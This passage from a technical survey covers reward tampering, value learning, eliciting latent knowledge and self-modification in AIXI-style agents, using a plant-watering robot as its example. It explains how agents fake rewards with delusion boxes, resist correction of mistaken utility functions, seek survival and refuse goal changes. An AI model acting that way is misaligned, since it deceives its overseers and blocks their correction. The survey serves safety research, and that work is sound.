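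The second version makes that correction but still fails. An agent using Bayes' theorem that knew the answer would be "cake" would already be certain of cake, so it would gain nothing by not asking. Armstrong's agent updates only when it hears the answer, so it can gain by not asking. He therefore requires that no action change the agent's expected probability for any utility function, a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics".

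The third version passes that test. The agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier to make, though it will find out before acting. Asking leaves the expected probability of cake at 50%, because cake is as likely to be the hard option as the easy one. But if cakes turn out to be easy, the answer moves the probability of cake from 0.5 to 0. Armstrong's final condition therefore requires the average to stay the same given any fact f:

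E[P(U | f, a)] = P(U | f)

An agent that meets this condition and judges its future actions by its future values has no reason to avoid or manipulate the answer. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

He also offers a cruder method, which compensates the agent for any change in its utility function. When the agent switches from u to v, its new utility is

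v − E[v | switch] + E[u | no switch]

If the agent expects 3 from v after switching and 10 from u without switching, the switch is worth 3 − 3 + 10 = 10, the same as not switching, so the agent has no reason to cause or prevent it. However, the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) develops several such methods for POMDPs, including rewards that depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability.

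*Value learners & wireheading* proposes checking designs of this kind by asking whether the agent would benefit from pressing a button that rewrote people's brains. It might if people's answers determine the updates and the agent predicts how its actions will influence those answers. The post suggests predicting the updates with a model that leaves out the agent's influence on them. This model would be wrong whenever the agent did have influence, but the error is deliberate because it prevents the agent from planning to use that influence.

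### Restricting the agent's actions

Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning, the subject of *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, keeps a simple update rule and restricts what the agent may do. The agent learns a utility function over states from the rewards it receives. It uses two sets of probabilities:

- B(r | s) is the probability of receiving reward r in state s, including the effect of any tampering.
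- C(r | s) is the probability that the right utility function gives state s the value r. The agent gets it from its prior probabilities for the candidate utility functions.

Without a restriction, an agent that learns its utility function from rewards behaves exactly like a reward maximiser. If it treats every reward as accurate, then after reward r in state s it keeps only the utility functions that give s the value r, so the expected utility of s is r.

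The paper shows this with a chess program that is unsure whether it should win or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to one that scores a loss as 1. Both score a neutral position as 0. The program can lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at 1. Only the second utility function is consistent with a reward of 1 for a loss, so the program would become certain that losing is good. It therefore expects a utility of 1 from this plan and 0 from the neutral position.

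The restriction allows an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward and every state the action might lead to. After a loss with the sensor fixed at 1, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it 1/3, so the program is not allowed to take an action that might lead to this state. Everitt and Hutter prove that under this restriction the expected posterior for each utility function equals its prior, which is Armstrong's first condition. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the program prefers the neutral position.

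The designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering, or inspect the agent's internal states to tell whether it has tampered. In a toy simulation with 20 states, a reward maximiser always chose a state with a faked maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent had only untampered states to choose from. The restriction doesn't forbid all tampering. In the neutral position, the program could fix its sensor at 0 without violating the restriction, but would gain nothing by doing so.

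The method needs B and C to match wherever there is no tampering. Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating C from a few states that the designer knows to be untampered. Two well-chosen states were enough in their simulation, which had ten candidate utility functions and seven possible rewards. Their theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and they leave longer interactions to later work.

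Even a perfect version would solve only half of the plant robot's problem. The formulas start from states, so the agent learns how much people value each state but must get the probability of each state from its model. A robot that didn't know whether model A or model B was right could learn exactly how much its owner values a watered plant and still misjudge how often it had watered one.

### When the agent replaces its model

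A link that is correct when the designer writes it can also stop making sense later. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose utility function refers to the states or objects in its model. If the agent adopts a better model, those states or objects may not exist in the new model, so the agent has to reinterpret its goal before it can plan.

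Suppose the plant robot starts with a model in which the soil is either dry or watered, and watered soil is worth 1. Later it learns a model with three conditions: dry, damp and waterlogged. The old utility function doesn't say what waterlogged soil is worth. One approach, which de Blanc takes, is to look for a mapping φ from new states to old ones that preserves the effects of the agent's actions, and then to define

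U′(new state) = U(φ(new state))

In the old model, pouring onto watered soil left it watered, and the sensor usually read wet. Both damp and waterlogged soil behave this way, so φ would map both to "watered" and the robot would give the highest score even to a plant that had drowned. The mapping preserves what the old model could represent, but that model never included the owner's preference for damp soil over waterlogged soil, so no mapping can recover it.

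An agent can avoid the crisis by never giving up its original terms. AIXI, for instance, keeps the same set of programs and changes only their weights. A utility function over those programs would keep its meaning, if someone could write one. But if the original terms are too narrow, the agent will explain its observations less and less well.

Kosoy's rewards avoid the problem differently. They depend on what the agent would observe under each course of action, and any model that predicts observations provides that. But a designer will usually start with a reward defined in one particular model, and *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* leaves open how best to extend it to other models. One option is the extension with the shortest description. Kosoy also sees no reason to expect de Blanc's method to produce a reward that obeys the averaging rule for mixtures.

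### Getting a model to report what it infers

John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values are a function of hidden variables in people's own models of the world. The plant's owner values the plant's health, which she infers, rather than a pattern of light on her retina or an exact arrangement of molecules in a pot. An agent that works for her has to find whatever corresponds to "the plant's health" in its own model, which may divide up the world differently. This is de Blanc's problem with two models in use at once, hers and the robot's. It may have no exact solution, because some things people care about might not correspond to anything real.

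One response is to train the agent to answer questions about its model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, examines this approach using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show. Another part, the reporter, takes the predictor's internal state as input and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

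Training could produce either of two reporters. One translates what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. The other works out what a person watching the cameras would believe. They give the same answers in every case that people can judge correctly, so the training data doesn't favour either. But if a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the first reporter answers that the diamond is gone and the second that it is still there.

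This is the problem of models A and B again, with people's answers in place of sensor readings. If the owner digs up the roots in 1,000 pots and labels them all correctly, "the soil is wet" and "the owner would conclude that the soil is wet" will both fit every label. If she makes a mistake, the second will fit better. More careful labelling reduces the number of cases in which the two differ but can't rule them out. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to favour the translator, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or slow. For each, they described a situation in which training could still produce the other reporter.

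Later experiments tried to find such information inside language models. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns and colleagues, 2022) used no labels and searched a model's internal activity for a feature that behaves like truth, in that the probabilities it gives to a statement and its negation add up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) then proved that many features unrelated to truth also meet this requirement, and found that the method could pick up other prominent features of the text. If a feature passes the test, so does its exact opposite, so consistency alone doesn't identify truth, much as readings alone don't identify a watered plant.

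Labels from trustworthy cases may help more. Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity in prompts without the name, and these could often recover the correct answer in prompts with it. So a link learned where people know the answer can carry over to cases where the model's output is wrong. But the researchers could tell that the classifiers worked because they had created the errors and knew every correct answer. A plant owner who can't inspect the roots would have to trust the classifier without that check.

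## What happens when observations stop or the agent itself is altered?

Every formula so far assumes that the agent is outside the world, so nothing that happens to the plant, the pump or the wiring can change how it chooses. The formulas also assume that the next observation always arrives. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating them.

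Ring and Orseau call this assumption unrealistic. Dewey distinguishes the agent, a mathematical function from histories to actions, from an "agent implementation", a physical object such as a robot that computes the function until something, such as a bucket of water, damages or changes it. Hibbard leaves the physical implementation out of his framework but suggests that an agent's model of its environment should include a model of its own hardware.

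### After the last observation

Suppose the plant robot's pump has failed. The robot can still water the plant by tipping itself over to empty its tank onto the soil. This works 95% of the time but always floods the electronics. The robot gets no reading afterward, so an accurate observation model gives both "wet" and "dry" a probability of 0.

Hay's identity sums P(e | h) P(h | policy) over complete histories. If a complete history must have a reading in every round, the sum for tipping over is 0, as if the plant were certain to stay dry. Counting "tip over, then nothing" as a complete history fixes this. That history has probability 1 if the robot tips over, and the plant is watered in 95% of such cases, so its derived utility is 0.95. Waiting scores 0 if the plant has no other source of water. The robot should therefore tip over, unless the owner also values the robot and has included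 that in U. A robot that scored 1 for each wet reading would stay upright, because it could score nothing once the readings stopped.

The observation model doesn't describe the plant after the last input, so later events count only through P(e | h). The robot may have good grounds for its 0.95, such as a sound model of tanks and soil, but no reading will ever correct that probability. Hay's argument about learning from error therefore doesn't apply beyond the last observation.

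Smaller risks can also distort the estimate. Suppose the pump works again, but each pour has a 10% chance of shorting out the robot before it gets a reading, whether or not the water reaches the soil. A wet reading now has probability 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.666 and a dry one 0.9 × 0.26 = 0.234, which add up to 0.9. Weighting them by 0.973 and 0.308 gives 0.72, but the plant's real chance of getting water is still 0.80. The missing 0.08 is the chance that the robot waters the plant and shorts out before the reading.

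### Why universal priors leave probability unassigned

An engineer would put the missing 10% into the robot's model deliberately, but a similar gap appears in Solomonoff induction and AIXI without anyone intending it.

The earlier toy predictor had two programs left after the box emitted 0, 1, 0, 1. A 6-bit program that prints 0101 and then computes forever without printing anything else would also fit those observations. With it included, the weights are 8/256 for the program that prints 0 next, 1/256 for the one that prints 1, and 4/256 for the silent one. Dividing each weight by the total gives a probability of 8/13 that the next bit is 0, 1/13 that it is 1, and 4/13 that no bit follows.

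The predictor can't discard silent programs, because no algorithm can always distinguish a program that will never print again from one that is still computing its next symbol. Probabilities that may add up to less than 1 form a semimeasure, and the shortfall is the semimeasure loss.

### The gap as a chance of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, meaning that it will receive no more observations and take no more actions. They prove that a reward maximiser values this kind of death exactly as it values entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The 0 follows from adding up rewards only while observations arrive, without the designer specifying it.

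This makes the agent's behaviour depend on where zero falls on its reward scale. A robot that gets 1 for a wet reading and 0 for a dry one earns an average of 0.74 per round by pouring. Destroying itself earns 0, so it keeps pouring. With 1 subtracted from every reward, pouring earns an average of −0.26 per round and destruction still earns 0, so the robot destroys itself at the first opportunity. Subtracting a constant normally makes no difference because every policy loses the same amount, but here the robot loses more the longer it survives.

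Martin and colleagues tentatively propose giving an agent negative rewards as a safety device, so that it would destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could improve itself further. They admit that such an agent would be a safety risk in its own right. Negative rewards also give the agent a reason to look for any way to destroy itself, including ways that harm people.

An agent that has to learn about its environment has a different problem, because surviving makes it more confident that it is safe. Suppose the robot starts by giving equal probability to two models. In one, each pour has a 10% chance of shorting it out, and in the other its circuits are waterproof. The models otherwise predict the same readings. Each pour it survives multiplies the odds in favour of waterproof circuits by 1/0.9. After 20 pours the odds are about 8 to 1, and the robot puts the chance that the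 next pour will short it out at 1.1%, even though the true chance is still 10% if its circuits aren't waterproof.

The update is correct. If half of all robots had waterproof circuits, 89% of those still running after 20 pours would be waterproof. But if none were waterproof, about 12 in 100 would survive 20 pours, and all 12 would underestimate the danger. The only evidence for the risky model would be the robot's own destruction, which it can't learn from.

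Martin and colleagues prove that in a computable environment with some risk of death, AIXI's estimate of that risk falls towards zero along the sequence of actions it takes. It may still believe that other actions would kill it, since an agent that always stays away from a cliff, for example, gets no evidence that it would survive the fall.

### The gap as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Wyeth and Hutter question whether the gap has anything to do with death, since a program that stops printing may only have stopped making predictions. They suggest treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations.

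To compare policies, the agent needs a single number for each. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a utility u that is never negative is

C(u) = integral from b = 0 to infinity of ν(u ≥ b)

Here ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the model definitely assigns to histories with a utility of at least b. In the example with the risk of a short, every history has a utility of at least 0.308, so ν is 1 up to b = 0.308. Between 0.308 and 0.973, ν is 0.666, the probability of a wet reading. The integral is therefore 0.308 + 0.665 × 0.666 = 0.751. This equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, and the distribution that produces it here gives all the missing probability to a dry reading.

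The table compares this with other ways of treating the missing 0.1.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Expected score for pouring |
|---|---|
| Death, with a score of 0 | 0.72 |
| Death, scored by the probability that the plant is watered | 0.80 |
| Ignorance, using the Choquet integral | 0.751 |
| Ignore it and scale up the other probabilities to total 1 | 0.80 |

The choice of treatment can affect what the robot does. Suppose a slower pour never caused a short but watered the plant only 77% of the time. The robot would prefer it under the treatments that give the ordinary pour 0.72 and 0.751, but an owner who cares only about the plant should prefer the ordinary pour. Scaling up gives the right answer here only because shorts are equally likely whether or not the water reaches the soil. If shorts happened only when the water missed, scaling up would give 0.89.

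For ordinary rewards, the two interpretations often agree. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of total discounted reward equals AIXI's usual value if rewards are never negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 forever, the same as death does.

They also give a "perilous" environment in which 0 isn't a possible reward. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, and each later one counts half as much as the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the end of the interaction is treated as death, but 4/3 under the Choquet integral, which assumes the worst possible continuation, a reward of 1 at every step. So a rule that assumes the worst can make an agent take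 more risks if the worst outcome it considers is still a small reward.

### Scoring histories that end

If the gap means death, the designer has to assign a utility to every finite history that might be the last, as well as to every infinite one. Wyeth and Hutter define a version of AIXI that maximises ordinary expected utility over both kinds. The Choquet integral gives the designer less freedom, because a history that breaks off always gets the utility of its worst possible continuation.

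That restriction doesn't suit an agent that cares about outcomes. The worst continuation of "tip over" is a long run of dry readings, but the history should score 0.95 because the plant probably got its water. The death interpretation allows this score, while the Choquet integral generally doesn't. But the death interpretation depends on the gap reflecting a real risk of destruction. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it does, and a program getting stuck in a loop isn't evidence that water will destroy the agent's circuit board.

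When histories are infinite, there may also be no best policy. In one example, the agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and later rewards don't count for less. The reward is 0.5 for pressing at step 2 and 0.99 for pressing at step 100. The agent can always get more by pressing one step later, but it gets nothing if it never presses.

To rule this out, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, meaning that any two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. The button example violates this, because a history in which the agent never presses the button has utility 0, while one that matches it for a million steps before the agent presses the button has utility almost 1. With a continuous utility function, an optimal policy always exists. Discounted sums of bounded rewards meet the requirement, and Hay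 avoids the problem by fixing the number of steps.

The Choquet integral also has a technical advantage. For suitable utility functions, a program can compute better and better lower bounds on the value of the best policy, which isn't generally possible for ordinary expected utility with negative rewards. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

### When a reward-seeker only wants to survive

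An agent can also keep receiving observations while something rewrites the program that chooses its actions. Ring and Orseau study this by placing the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and change it. An outside device runs whatever code is stored there. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action, a program for the delusion box and the code it proposes to run next, and its observation includes the code it will actually run.

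They define a survival agent as one that scores 1 whenever its code is the same as its original code, and 0 otherwise. They then argue that a reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves in exactly the same way. The argument covers a special case with three conditions:

- The agent's code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0.
- The agent can fake its reward and still see what is really happening.
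- The agent already knows how its environment works.

The agent can set its reward to 1 at every step while its original code is running, but the reward is 0 once the simpleton takes over. Its reward therefore matches the survival agent's utility, which is 1 exactly when the code is intact. Both agents count future steps the same way, so they have the same best policies.

Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect the same of agents that have to learn, and say the result has a more general meaning. The most likely generalisation is that an agent with a guaranteed supply of maximum reward has nothing left to do but protect it. The exact equivalence between the reward-seeker and the survival agent would fail if there were a third possible program that only set the reward to 1. In a safe environment, the reward-seeker would have no reason to avoid being replaced by that program, but the survival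 agent would.

A goal-seeker can't watch for danger while it uses the box, so Ring and Orseau suggest it might first find a safe state by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, but it differs from a survival agent because keeping its code intact doesn't guarantee that it learns anything.

A robot with the derived utility also has a reason to survive, but only as long as it can still help the plant. It would tip itself over to save the plant, whereas a reward-seeker that had fixed its own reward at 1 would let the plant die.

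### Changing the utility function

An agent with access to its own code could also change its goal. The plant robot had no reason to do so when it scored predicted futures with its present program, and Hibbard proves a general version of this. At each step, his agent's policy chooses both an action and the policy to use next. It picks the pair with the highest expected score under its present utility function, and switches policy only if that gives a strictly higher expected score.

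The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history the agent switches to another policy because that policy is strictly better. Then there must be at least one possible next observation after which the other policy has a strictly higher value. But the original policy would have chosen the best available action and successor policy at that point, so nothing can have a higher value, and the agent therefore never switches.

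The proof assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program, an assumption that Ring and Orseau drop. The proof applies to any utility function, good or bad. For example, a robot that values wet sensor readings would refuse to be changed into one that values the plant itself.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three agent designs and shows that the result depends on how the agent evaluates its future. The plant robot can illustrate all three. In the two-round task with a penalty of 0.1 for a second pour, the best plan scores 0.918. Suppose the robot can pour now and also replace its utility function with one that gives 1 to everything. It would then have no reason to pour again after a dry reading, so assume it waits.

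| Design | How it evaluates the future | Score if it keeps its utility function | Score if it replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 0.918 | 1 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, expecting to keep its present policy | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Realistic | By its present function, expecting to follow whatever policy it will have then | 0.918 | 0.80 |

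The hedonistic robot makes the change, and only the realistic robot has a reason to refuse it. The ignorant robot is indifferent, so it might damage itself by accident. An expectimax planner that doesn't account for changes to its own software is ignorant in this sense.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will make only harmless changes to itself, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. This is stronger than Hibbard's result, which shows that one optimal policy doesn't modify itself. But their guarantee covers only the situations the agent reaches, and it assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, whereas Hibbard's result holds even for ignorant agents. It also doesn't stop the agent from tampering with its observations.

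If the designers of a realistic agent made a mistake in its utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the designers intended the function to change as the agent learned, the agent may turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also remove any built-in tendency to explore that lowers its expected score.

Heinisch explored similar designs in a 2012 LessWrong post, *Universal agents and utility functions*. Her Agent 1 uses its present utility function and acts as if that function will not change. Agent 2 adds up the utility it will experience at each step, using whatever function it has at the time. Agent 3 judges everything by its final utility function. She tested them on the "Simpleton Gambit", which offers an agent maximum utility forever if it agrees to become a simpleton. Agent 3 always accepts. Agent 2 accepts if the future gain outweighs the loss measured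 by its present function. Heinisch preferred Agent 2 and invited readers to find its flaws.

One commenter proposed an Agent 4, which judges the future by its present utility function but expects its later choices to follow whatever utility function it has then. This is essentially the realistic design. Another commenter showed why this expectation matters with an example in which an agent sends A or B twice, and a program will change the agent's utility function between the two choices.

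| Messages sent | Utility before the change | Utility after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | −1 |
| A, B | −1 | 10 |
| B, A | 0 | 0 |
| B, B | 1 | 1 |

An agent that ignores the change sends A and expects to score 10. It then sends B, which scores −1 under its original function. An agent that accounts for the change sends B first, because it will send B again, and scores 1 rather than −1.

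### Including AIXI in its own predictions

A realistic agent has to predict its own later behaviour. AIXI can't do this by treating itself as part of the environment, because it considers only environments that a program can simulate or approximate in a certain way, and AIXI itself isn't one of them. Meulemans and colleagues point out that if two AIXI agents met, each would face an environment outside the class it considers. Genewein and colleagues credit Meulemans and colleagues' theory of self-predicting agents with addressing both problems.

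In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures*, Wyeth and Hutter examine a more direct repair called "Joint AIXI", which applies Solomonoff's distribution to the whole sequence of actions and observations. The agent therefore tries to predict its own actions as well as its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. The agent's actions may come from a process that none of its hypotheses describes, so the usual learning guarantees don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

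Joint AIXI's predictions can then provably fail in one of the simplest possible environments, where each observation just copies the last action. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never settles on this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole run of copied observations shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. AIXI's standard model doesn't have this problem. It includes the copying environment as one of its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to the run never falls below a fixed positive number.

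The unassigned probability matters here too. If the predictor scales up its probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1, it eventually learns any deterministic environment, even when an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely that anything similar holds for environments with randomness, but the question is open.

The negative result applies to joint AIXI, not AIXI, and it depends on the adversary. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce a sequence that defeats its predictor. Nobody has proved whether it would learn to behave well in ordinary environments. Wyeth and Hutter favour another approach, reflective AIXI, which gives the agent and its hypotheses access to the same oracle, so that the agent is among the things it can predict. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat an opportunity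 to improve its own hardware or code.
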